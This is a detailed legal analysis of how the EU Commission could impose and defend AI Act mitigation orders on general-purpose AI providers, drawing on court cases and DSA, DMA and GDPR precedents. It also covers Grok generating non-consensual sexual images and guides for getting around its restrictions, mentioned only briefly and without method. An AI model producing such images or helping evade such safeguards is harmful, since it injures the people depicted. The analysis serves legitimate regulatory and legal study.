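The AI Act doesn't clearly allow the Commission to fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but a commitment may not count as "requested" because the provider offers it. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, both list broken commitments as a separate ground for a fine. In 2013, for example, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browser.

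The Commission might argue that a commitment becomes a requested measure once it is binding. Article 6(2) of its Implementing Regulation partly supports this argument, because it refers to "measures requested" under Article 93(3), which deals only with commitments. But Article 6(2) then mentions broken commitments separately, as if they were something different. A court would probably be reluctant to approve a fine on such an unclear basis.

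Article 6(2) allows the European Commission to reopen a fining case it had closed if the provider breaks its commitments. The Commission could then fine the provider for the original infringement, if it can prove one. If there was never a fining case, there would be nothing to reopen, and the Commission's best response would be to order the promised safeguard under Article 93(1)(b), relying on the earlier evaluation if it is still current, and fine the provider if it refuses. The provider would have gained time, but would have trouble arguing that a safeguard it had proposed itself was unreasonable.

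### Why commitments get less scrutiny in court

The leading case on commitments, *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), concerned an agreement by Alrosa, a Russian producer, to sell De Beers rough diamonds worth $800 million a year for five years. The Commission feared that this would strengthen De Beers' dominance. The companies jointly offered to reduce the sales to $275 million a year, but after comments from competitors and others, the Commission wanted the sales to end. De Beers then offered on its own to stop buying Alrosa's diamonds from 2009, and the Commission made that commitment binding in 2006.

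Alrosa sued because it was about to lose its largest customer. The EU's lower court annulled the decision, partly because it thought a complete end to the sales went further than necessary. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment, holding that the Commission had to check only whether the commitments addressed its concerns and whether the companies had offered less onerous ones that would also do so adequately. The Commission didn't have to look for milder solutions itself, and the courts should intervene only if its assessment was manifestly wrong.

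The Court gave two reasons for this lighter test. A company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could impose. And the Commission can accept them without completing the investigation it would need to prove an infringement.

The first reason applies equally to the AI Act, whose rule on commitments closely resembles the one in competition law. The second is weaker under the Act, because the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can threaten a mitigation order, and so will often know enough about the model to compare several safeguards. Still, the lighter test would probably apply to a provider that challenged its own commitment. The provider's customers would have a better argument for closer review because they hadn't agreed to the commitment, but Alrosa lost even though it hadn't agreed to De Beers' commitment.

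A provider should therefore be careful about what it offers first. Suppose the Commission wants Model M's cyber functions suspended for a year (order B in the previous section). To order this, it would have to explain why better classifiers and identity checks (order A) weren't enough. If the provider offers the suspension itself, the Commission needn't consider the alternative. The provider should first offer the classifiers and identity checks in writing, with evidence that they work. If the Commission rejects that offer without a good reason, a court would have a milder proposal to compare with the suspension.

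### TikTok Lite: from launch to withdrawal

In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for gift vouchers. The Commission worried that the programme was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched it without first doing the risk assessment that the DSA requires.

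| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The Commission demanded TikTok's risk assessment within 24 hours |
| 22 April | It opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards |
| 24 April | TikTok suspended them voluntarily |
| 5 August | The Commission made TikTok's commitments binding and closed the case |

TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another one that would get around the commitment. The procedure took 105 days from its formal opening, and the Commission never had to prove that TikTok had broken the law. TikTok had two days to respond to the threatened suspension, instead of the ten working days that Article 18 normally guarantees.

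The case shows that the threat of an urgent measure can make a company act before the authority imposes anything. But TikTok could give up the programme fairly easily because it was new, available in only two EU countries and separate from the main app. Anyone could also check whether the rewards had gone. A commitment to improve Model M's classifiers would need a target, a reliable test and access for outside evaluators, so negotiating it would probably take longer than 105 days.

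## How can an order be challenged in court, and what would the judges examine?

A provider that receives a mitigation order can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, normally within two months and ten days. The judges would decide for themselves whether the Commission had the power to make the order. They would also check whether the evaluation's results were accurate and complete, and whether those results justified the order, but they wouldn't repeat the evaluation.

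Suing doesn't automatically suspend the order, and several recent cases under the EU's other digital laws took more than two years. Companies replace their best models within months, so a provider could win after it has retired the model. The judge's early decision on whether to suspend the order may therefore matter more than the final ruling.

### Where and when to sue

Article 263 TFEU gives four grounds for annulment: the institution lacked the power to act, it broke an essential procedural rule, it broke the Treaties or another legal rule, or it misused its powers. Misuse means using a power for something other than its intended purpose, and companies rarely prove it.

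The General Court hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026). The provider has two months to sue from the day it receives the order, and the court's rules add ten days for distance, wherever the company is based. If an order arrived on Tuesday 2 February 2027, the last day to sue would be Monday 12 April.

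The judges can annul part of an order if the rest makes sense without it, but they can't rewrite the order. If they thought order A (better classifiers and identity checks) would have been enough for the invented Model M, they could annul order B (a year's suspension of the model's cyber functions) but not put A in its place. The Commission could also issue a new order after an annulment. If the judges annulled the first one only because it lacked reasons, the Commission may adopt the same order with a fuller explanation, and the provider will have gained little more than a delay.

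### Can a provider challenge a "request"?

In *IBM v Commission* (1981), IBM tried to stop a competition case early by challenging the letter that set out the Commission's objections. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge. A company can challenge an act only if it has binding legal effects and clearly changes the company's legal position, whatever the act is called. The letter was only a step towards a possible decision, and IBM could challenge any decision that followed.

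A mitigation order should pass this test because the Commission can fine a provider for refusing it, even though Article 93 calls the order a "request".

| Act of the Commission | Can the provider sue? |
|---|---|
| Invitation to a structured dialogue | No, because the provider can decline |
| Decision requesting access to a model | Yes, because refusal can lead to a fine |
| Mitigation order | Probably, for the same reason |
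| Decision making commitments binding | Yes, but the judges review it lightly |
| Preliminary findings | No, because they only prepare a decision on a fine |
| Fine | Yes, and the judges can change the amount |

A provider that ignores the order and waits to challenge the fine takes a risk, because the order becomes final if the provider doesn't challenge it in time. Article 277 TFEU lets a party question an older act after the deadline, but only if the act is of general application, as the General Court explained in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). A mitigation order applies to one company, so this exception doesn't cover it. A provider that isn't sure whether a letter from the Commission is an order should therefore sue within the deadline.

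The Commission can prevent this confusion by including the notice about legal remedies that Article 18 of the product-checks law requires. If it leaves the notice out, the provider has some basis for arguing that the court should excuse a late filing.

### Customers, rivals and victims

Anyone other than the provider will find it hard to sue. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), an importer challenged a Commission decision that refused to let Germany lower its import duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that people to whom a decision isn't addressed must show that it affects them individually, because of an attribute or circumstance that sets them apart from everyone else. The importer couldn't show this, because anybody could import clementines.

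Anybody can subscribe to Model M, so a challenge by a security firm that lost the model's cyber functions would probably fail, however much the firm depended on them. The firm would have a better chance if the order ended a contract made specifically for it and it had taken part in the procedure. Alrosa was in a similar position when it sued over De Beers' commitment to stop buying its diamonds.

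Outsiders must also show that the order directly affects their legal position, which requires that the provider have no choice about how to carry it out. Order B leaves the provider almost no choice. But if an order only sets a target for how many attacks succeed, the provider has many ways to meet it, so even a customer in an unusual position might fail this test.

Member state governments don't have to meet these conditions. France could, for example, challenge an order against the French developer Mistral, or one against an American company whose model French hospitals use.

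A customer may be able to challenge an order in the EU courts by going through a national court. If the customer sues the provider for breach of contract and the provider argues that the order left it no choice, the national judge can ask the Court of Justice whether the order is valid. Anyone who clearly could have challenged the order directly in the EU courts but missed the deadline can't use this route.

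Outsiders with an interest in the result can also support one side in a case. A German trade association supported Amazon before the General Court, and the European consumer organisation BEUC supported the Commission. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has announced it will join the social network X in challenging a Commission fine. An American AI company could hope for the same support.

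A hospital that thinks the Commission is doing too little about Model M is in an even weaker position. Article 265 TFEU allows actions for failure to act, but the hospital would first have to call on the Commission to act and wait two months. If the Commission hadn't stated its position by then, the hospital would have another two months to sue. A letter explaining why the Commission won't intervene normally ends the hospital's claim. And because the Commission "may" request measures under Article 93, the hospital could hardly prove that it had a duty to do so.

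If a company that builds on someone else's model makes a complaint that leads to a fining case, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to hear the company's views before closing the case. This would help the company argue that the closing decision concerns it individually, but it wouldn't give the company a right to a mitigation order.

### Did the Commission have the power?

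A provider might argue that its model falls outside Article 93, for instance because the company is still testing it and hasn't put it on the market. Judges interpret the Act themselves and don't defer to the Commission's reading or its guidelines. If they agreed with the provider, they would annul the order however dangerous the model was. The Commission's best reply for Model M is that anyone in the EU can use it.

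A provider could instead deny that its model poses a "systemic" risk. Amazon made a similar argument under the DSA, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It argued that online marketplaces, unlike banks, don't depend on one another, so they can't form a system or cause systemic risks. The General Court answered that the DSA covers risks to society that could affect a significant part of the population. The AI Act has its own definition, which requires that the harm can spread at scale. But the Commission could cite the ruling to argue that a single model can pose a systemic risk even if its failure wouldn't make other models fail.

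The provider can also ask the judges under Article 277 to disregard the Implementing Regulation as unlawful, but only if the disputed rule is the legal basis of the order or has a direct legal connection with it. The ordinary form of order B is based on Article 93, so the provider would gain nothing by challenging the Implementing Regulation's doubtful power to impose interim measures. That challenge would matter only if the Commission used the power to suspend a model.

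A similar argument succeeded in a case about fees. Large platforms pay the Commission for supervising them, and the fee depends partly on their number of users. The Commission set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. According to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*, Meta and TikTok won because the method was an essential part of the fee and the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that supplements a law. A provider facing interim measures could similarly argue that the Commission had used an implementing act for something such an act can't do.

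Meta and TikTok's victory had no immediate effect on the fees, because the General Court temporarily kept the annulled decisions in force. The court could do the same for an unlawful AI order if removing a safeguard immediately would be dangerous.

The limits of Article 277 may soon change. The General Court allowed Amazon to challenge the DSA's user threshold and the duties attached to it. The Commission won the case but has appealed on this point, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). Amazon has appealed too (MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). If the Commission succeeds, AI providers may have to limit Article 277 arguments to the specific rule that an order applies.

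### How closely would judges examine the evidence?

When an EU institution has to make a complex technical assessment, the courts normally ask whether it made a manifest error, not which expert they would have believed. If reasonable specialists could conclude from the tests that Model M was dangerous, a provider can't win just by finding other specialists who disagree.

Judges check the Commission's evidence for themselves. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottle machines. The Court of Justice confirmed that the prohibition was void. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess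 the situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

| What judges would check | Question about Model M | Best evidence for the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did three of the 40 attacks really succeed? | Complete records of every run |
| Reliability and consistency | Would another team get a similar result? | A repeat by different experts |
| Completeness | Did the tests include account suspensions and the latest filters? | A test of the public product shortly before the order |
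| Support for the conclusion | Does success in a simulation show a danger to European organisations? | Specialists' findings about real networks |

*Tetra Laval* is especially relevant because the merger decision in that case, like a mitigation order, rested on a prediction. The Court required particularly good evidence where the predicted harm depended on a long chain of cause and effect. A concern about Model M involves such a chain, from what the model can do in a test to what criminals would do with it. The Commission has less to prove under Article 93, but that doesn't excuse faulty records or missing tests.

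Two rulings from 2026 help show which evidence counts. The first concerned Technius, the company behind the adult website Stripchat. Technius had told the Commission that the site had about 31 million monthly users, below the DSA's 45-million threshold. It had reached this figure by deducting the 49% of visitors who it said had left after viewing one page. The Commission thought the figure for unique visitors already excluded such visits, and counted about 62 million.

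According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the General Court let the Commission reject Technius's user figures as long as it gave sufficient reasons. The Commission didn't have to do an analysis that Technius had failed to do. It also didn't help Technius that the DSA prescribes no method for counting users. A provider that objects that the AI Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, or no standard test, would probably get a similar answer.

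Technius later recalculated its user count as about 37 million. PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports that the new figure didn't help its case, because the Commission could rely on the information available when it made its decision.

Meta was luckier with its timing. On 31 July 2023, it limited how many items each Facebook Marketplace user could list, which removed the criterion that the Commission used to identify business users. On 5 September, the Commission designated Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the most powerful online platforms. The General Court annulled the designation because the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years without taking the change into account.

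For Model M, the timing of a better filter could decide the outcome of a challenge. If the provider introduces the filter five weeks before the order and tells the Commission, the Commission has to analyse it. If the provider introduces it five weeks after the order, it can ask for a review but can't use the filter to show that the original order was unlawful.

The judges may appoint their own expert, though they rarely do. The expert would need the model as it was when the Commission made the order, along with its filters and monitoring system. The Commission should therefore require the provider to keep a working copy of all of them.

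### Was the procedure fair?

A provider could argue that the Commission gave it too little time or withheld the test records. To get the order annulled, it normally has to show that it could have defended itself better with a proper hearing, but not that the Commission would have decided differently. For example, if the provider's engineers could have shown that the three successful attacks succeeded only against an outdated filter, refusing to show them the records would be a serious mistake.

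The Commission has itself benefited from this rule. When Amazon asked the General Court to suspend part of its DSA duties, the court's President asked the company a question and relied on its answer without letting the Commission respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union set the suspension aside in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), partly because the Commission's arguments might have led to a different result.

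The Commission can best defend an order if it has sent the provider the evidence and answered the provider's objections. Meta complained that the Commission had used new evidence in its final decision, but the General Court found that the Commission had fully respected Meta's rights. Meta had answered the Commission's preliminary view after only eight days, but its complaint wasn't about the deadline, so the ruling doesn't show that eight days would be enough to examine an AI model.

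A developer can challenge the Commission's explanation separately from its evidence. Even with excellent evidence, the Commission may lose if its decision doesn't explain how that evidence led to the order. In the Marketplace case, the General Court found parts of the explanation "hypothetical and incomplete", so Meta couldn't understand why the Commission had designated the service and the judges couldn't review the decision.

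The Commission only has to answer a provider's important arguments. An order for Model M should explain why the successful attacks matter outside the simulation and why the provider's own proposal isn't enough. The Commission can't safely wait for its lawyers to give these explanations in court.

Detailed reasons in an order could also help criminals if those reasons describe exactly how the filters failed. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court weighed business secrecy against the public's right to understand a judgment. It refused to hide the changes to Marketplace, which Meta had already published on its website. The case for keeping the details of a working attack secret is much stronger. The Commission could put those details in a confidential annex that the provider and the judges can read, and write the rest of the order so that it makes sense without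 them.

### Was the burden excessive?

Amazon argued that the DSA's duties violated its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter. The General Court agreed that the duties restricted this freedom, because they could be expensive, affect how the company organised its work or require difficult technical solutions. An order to rebuild Model M's filters would restrict its developer's freedom in the same way, so the Commission would have to justify the order.

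The court found the DSA's restrictions justified. It asked only whether lawmakers had chosen a manifestly inappropriate measure, and held that the existence of milder alternatives wasn't enough to prove they had. The Commission may cite this reasoning in its defence, but it doesn't apply well to a mitigation order because the judges were reviewing a law that reflected broad political choices by the Parliament and the Council. Article 93 lets the Commission impose a measure on a single company only if the measure is "necessary", so a milder safeguard that works equally well should be a strong argument against the order.

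When Amazon argued that the Commission's economic forecasts for the DSA were unreliable, the General Court replied that such forecasts don't bind lawmakers. But the court probably wouldn't excuse the Commission for ignoring the cost of an order, because the Commission can ask the provider and its customers for actual figures.

The Commission's best reply is that the provider's milder safeguard wouldn't reach the level of protection it has chosen.

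### Order B before the judges

Suppose the Commission suspends Model M's cyber functions for a year. A poorly prepared order would rely on the original 40 test runs, make no exception for people who defend networks, and not mention better classifiers. To prepare the order well, the Commission would set a maximum success rate of 0.5% before testing, run the attack 400 times, have specialists examine real networks, and let the provider's outside experts see the records. It would also exempt verified defenders and end the suspension as soon as new classifiers reached the target.

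| Provider's argument | Badly prepared order | Well-prepared order |
|---|---|---|
| The model is out of scope | Fails | Fails |
| The concern is unsubstantiated | Could succeed | Probably fails |
| The hearing was inadequate | Succeeds if important records stayed secret | Probably fails |
| The reasons are missing | Probably succeeds | Fails |
| The measure is disproportionate | Probably succeeds | Probably fails, though less certainly |
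| The Implementing Regulation is unlawful | Fails | Fails |

The badly prepared order is most vulnerable because it doesn't address order A. Unless the regulator explains why it didn't choose A, the judges can't tell whether A would have been enough. The provider can therefore challenge both the reasons given for the order and its proportionality on the basis of this omission.

The well-prepared order could still fail if the Commission can't explain why it chose a target of 0.5% rather than 2%. The stricter target prevents only 15 more successful attacks a year, at an extra cost of €80 million. The Commission would need to show, for example, that a few of those attacks could shut down hospitals or a power grid. It should also keep dated notes to prove it chose the target before the tests.

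The recent DSA and DMA rulings support this assessment. Amazon lost when it disputed that large marketplaces were risky (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025), and Technius lost when it disputed the Commission's count. Meta won on Marketplace because the Commission had skipped an analysis, and Meta and TikTok won on fees because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act. Four results are too few to establish a rule, and none concerned an order to change a product. But they suggest that an AI provider should look for a step the regulator missed before asking judges to decide how dangerous its model is.

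### If the Commission imposes a fine

Judges have more power over a fine than over an order. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission fined Model M's provider €200 million for refusing order B, the judges could agree that the refusal deserved a fine but reduce it to €120 million. They could also raise it to €250 million, if that was within the legal maximum.

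This power covers the amount of the fine, so it doesn't allow the judges to redesign the safeguard. An annulled order is treated as if it had never existed, so if the provider challenged order B in time and won, a fine for refusing it should be annulled too. A provider that refuses an order while its case is pending therefore risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it loses.

X's case may show how the judges use this power under the new digital laws. In December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million, the first fine for breaking the DSA. X complains that the investigation was "incomplete and superficial", according to a statement reproduced by ADF International, a campaign group that supports its case. If the judges examine that investigation closely, AI providers will have a better idea of how the court would treat a disputed evaluation.

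### Suspending the order until judgment

Under Article 278 TFEU, a provider can ask the President of the General Court to suspend an order until the main judgment. Article 279 allows other temporary measures, such as letting the provider use a milder safeguard. The provider must have a serious argument against the order and show that waiting for the main judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the provider's interest against the public's.

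The first condition is fairly easy to meet. One argument is enough if it isn't obviously unfounded and raises a question too difficult to settle quickly. In March 2024, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice decided that Amazon's challenge to the DSA's rules on advertising met this standard. Twenty months later, the General Court rejected Amazon's whole case.

Proving irreparable harm is harder, because the courts normally assume that money can repair a financial loss, even if a later claim for damages might fail. A company that fears losing customers has to show that some legal or structural obstacle would stop it from winning them back. Amazon's expert suggested that sellers might get used to another platform and stay there. The Vice-President dismissed this as a hypothesis, because the expert hadn't assessed how likely it was.

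The provider of Model M would therefore need more than a forecast of lost sales. It might show that its customers were about to sign five-year contracts with a rival, or that the suspension would bankrupt it before the court decided the case, though a large company with many other products could hardly claim that it faced bankruptcy. The provider should submit this evidence with its application, because it will rarely get a chance to add more.

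An order that exposed business secrets would be easier to suspend than order B. The DSA required Amazon to publish details of the advertisements on its site, including how long they ran and how many people they reached. The Vice-President accepted that the harm from publication would be irreparable, since nobody could identify everyone who had read the information or calculate the damage. Having to publish Model M's filters might also cause irreparable harm, but showing them to the Commission's experts in confidence probably wouldn't.

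Even so, Amazon lost when the Vice-President weighed the interests. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and nothing suggested that publication would threaten the company's existence or long-term development. Suspending the duty, by contrast, could have delayed the protection of internet users for several years.

A capable AI model could pose a more serious danger. In 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis, the Court of Justice refused to suspend the EU's worldwide ban on British beef exports. It accepted that the ban was hurting the British economy but gave priority to public health. If Model M could help someone shut down a hospital, the Commission could similarly argue that patients' deaths would be irreversible, while the company could regain its right to sell the model if the order were later annulled.

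Two parts of the Amazon ruling are less helpful to the Commission. The Vice-President relied on lawmakers' judgement that very large platforms were risky, whereas the Commission's claim that Model M is dangerous would rest on one evaluation that the provider disputes. The Vice-President also didn't want to free Amazon from duties that still applied to comparable platforms. A mitigation order may bind only one provider, so suspending it could put that provider back on equal terms with its competitors.

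A judge could also suspend part of an order. If order B didn't apply for a year and nothing replaced it, Model M would be responsible for 70 more successful attacks, causing €140 million of harm, while the provider and its customers would save €100 million. If the provider adopted order A's safeguards in the meantime, there would be only 15 more successful attacks than under B, causing €30 million of harm, and the saving would be €80 million. The provider should therefore offer to adopt A's safeguards when it asks for B's suspension. The offer could help when the judge weighs the interests, but the provider would still have to prove irreparable harm.

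A temporary suspension can also be valuable. In July 2023, the General Court's Vice-President suspended the contested decision until the court could rule on Amazon's request. In September, its President kept the duty to publish advertising details suspended. By the time the Vice-President of the Court of Justice ended the suspension in March 2024, Amazon had avoided publishing the information for about seven months, long enough for an AI company to launch a new model.

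### When the model is gone before the judgment

Amazon waited over 28 months for the General Court's judgment. Meta's judgment came almost 33 months after the decision it challenged. The court can use an expedited procedure, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, got a judgment on its DMA designation in about eight months in 2024. But a dispute over hundreds of test runs and confidential logs may be too complicated for that procedure. If order B began in February 2027 and the case over Model M took as long as Amazon's, the one-year suspension would have ended well over a year before the judgment.

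The court wouldn't necessarily close the case if the regulator repealed the order. In April 2025, the Commission repealed Marketplace's designation for the future because Meta had made further changes. The General Court still ruled on the original designation, because the repeal didn't undo the DMA duties Meta had been under until then. The court explained that a company may still need an annulment to stop an institution from repeating its mistake, or to support a claim for damages. Technius also kept its interest in the case, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

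The provider of Model M could use either reason. It might expect the Commission to impose the same suspension on its next model, or it might want compensation for the customers it lost. Its position would be weaker if it had retired Model M before the order took effect, because the order would then have done it little harm. The judges have to consider the question even if the Commission doesn't raise it.

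Damages would be hard to obtain. The provider would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, an actual loss, and a direct link between the breach and the loss. A mistake in a difficult technical assessment often won't be serious enough. Even if it is, the provider would have to separate sales lost because of the order from sales lost because a competitor had released a better model.

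Asking the Commission to lift the order may be faster than suing. Meta made its last relevant changes to Marketplace in January 2024 and got the designation repealed 15 months later, more than a year before the judgment. A provider that has improved its filter can file its case before the deadline and also send the Commission new test results while the judges consider the old ones.

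## What happened when European regulators ordered technical changes under other laws?

There is no mitigation order to study, so the nearest evidence comes from four cases under EU data protection and platform law. Two companies gave in within weeks because a regulator had blocked, or was asking a court to block, something they wanted to keep doing. Writing detailed technical requirements was much slower. The Commission took six months to write them for Apple, and the last deadline is in June 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of the technical demands in these cases was justified.

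These laws use different tests from the one in Article 93, which depends on an evaluation of a model and a concern about systemic risk. Data protection authorities act when a company misuses personal data. Under the DSA, the Commission looks for a breach of a platform's duty to assess and reduce the risks of its service. The DMA gives the largest platforms fixed duties towards their competitors, whether or not their products are dangerous.

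### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, traces its investigation to press reports about such technical problems. Ten days after the bug, the Garante used its emergency powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

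On 11 April, the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI made certain changes. OpenAI had to publish a privacy policy explaining its use of people's data, let people object to that use, and ask users their age (Chiara, 2025). Most of this was due by 30 April. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 30 September to introduce a proper age-verification system.

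ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the ban. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The age check was weak at first because it relied on what users said about themselves. The ban got quick results partly because OpenAI could meet some of the demands by adding text and a few buttons.

The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante accused OpenAI of, among other things, training ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also accused OpenAI of not carrying out the campaign ordered in April 2023. That charge is the closest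 parallel to an AI Act fine for ignoring a mitigation order. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that the Garante took OpenAI's cooperation into account when it set the amount.

OpenAI challenged the fine and the order to run a new campaign in Rome's civil court. The lawsuit automatically put the campaign order on hold. In March 2025, the court also suspended the fine, on the condition that OpenAI obtain a guarantee for the full €15 million from a bank or insurer. A guarantee wouldn't protect anyone from a model running without its safeguards, because it only ensures that a public authority gets its money.

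A year later, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority in cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the 2023 ban, but the Irish authority didn't formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU base until 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its fining case.

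The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on continuing breaches. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, which would also have forced her to examine the breaches themselves before deciding who had the power to punish them. She held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have transferred all of it to Ireland.

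The judge decided only this one of OpenAI's ten arguments. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI didn't challenge the 2023 ban in this case, so the judgment doesn't settle whether the ban was lawful either.

A provider is unlikely to defeat a mitigation order by opening an office in Dublin, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models and the case can't move to another authority. The 2023 ban is the more useful precedent. Its closest equivalent would be an emergency restriction under Article 93(1)(c), which the Commission would lift once the provider had added specified safeguards. The Garante could act ten days after the bug because it didn't need an evaluation, and Article 93(1)(c) doesn't require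 one either. But a safeguard such as a good classifier takes longer to build than a privacy notice takes to write, and nobody can check it just by reading it.

### Grok's training data in Ireland

In 2024, the social network X used its European users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Irish data protection regulator, which supervises X for the whole EU, thought this endangered users' rights. In August it applied to Ireland's High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Pinsent Masons explains that this section lets the regulator ask for an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting the use of data. The regulator had never used this power.

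X was given no deadline, but the urgent court hearing had much the same effect. On 8 August, X agreed to stop training Grok on posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). Irish Legal News' *X to suspend use of EU users’ data for training AI chatbot* describes this promise to the court as voluntary and dates the start of the case to the same week. X had called the order the regulator wanted "unwarranted" and "overbroad", according to *Data Protection Commission resolves case against X's AI tool Grok*, an anonymous online account.

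On 4 September, X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). No judge ruled on whether the training had been lawful, and the regulator opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

The Irish regulator got its result in days, but X had already been processing the posts for almost three months. Syrenis' *Irish Regulator Wins Battle Against X’s AI Model* (2024), a software vendor's blog post, reports that X's undertaking included deleting the data. Deleting posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and removing that reliably could mean retraining the model. Stopping a company before an irreversible step is therefore much more useful than stopping it afterwards. For systemic risk, the clearest example of such a step is publishing a dangerous model's weights.

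X gave its undertaking to the Irish High Court, and a company that breaks one can be in contempt of court. The AI Act, by contrast, doesn't clearly provide for a fine if a provider breaks its commitments. The Commission can't rely on contempt, because it makes its own decisions instead of asking a judge for an order. It can still negotiate commitments as precise as X's, which identified the data by date and source.

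### Grok's images and the Digital Services Act

The second Grok case is closest in subject to a mitigation order because it concerns the safeguards on a generative AI product. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Users then began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000.

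The Commission first ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *EU orders Musk’s Grok AI to keep data after nudes outcry*, 2026). On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission is also investigating whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

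The Commission warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service" (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*). It didn't publish a list of required safeguards or a deadline for them. X had already made some changes, but an official told reporters that they hadn't convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*).

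The official had good reason to be sceptical. In January, xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation, but in June Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Reuters also reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

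The Commission hadn't finished the case by 3 December 2026, 311 days after opening it. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, such as the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks. InSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists only two other companies fined under the DSA, Temu and AliExpress. The Commission doesn't appear to have imposed interim measures over Grok, so X has had no binding safeguard to challenge in court.

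Commission officials say that their decisions must survive in court and that they want better services rather than fines for their own sake. This reasonably explains a slow fine, but it explains less well why the Commission didn't impose interim measures, which exist for urgent cases and don't require a final finding that X broke the law. TikTok suspended its Lite rewards two days after a similar threat, but it only had to switch off a minor programme. X could respond to the threat over Grok with partial changes because "meaningful adjustments" isn't a measurable target. If the Commission had set a limit on how often Grok could produce such images in a test, X would have found it much harder to dismiss the findings that Wired and Reuters reported.

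Vergnolle also found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the DSA mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving integrated services out of their risk reports at will.

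The same problem could arise under the AI Act if a provider assessed its model but not the tools it had connected to the model. A mitigation order at least starts from the Commission's own evaluation. It would also go to the model's provider, so the Commission wouldn't need to show that the chatbot belongs to a social network. But the Commission would have to show that the model itself poses a systemic risk. A large number of illegal images on one platform isn't enough to prove that, because the harm could come from X's "edit image" button and its huge audience as much as from the model.

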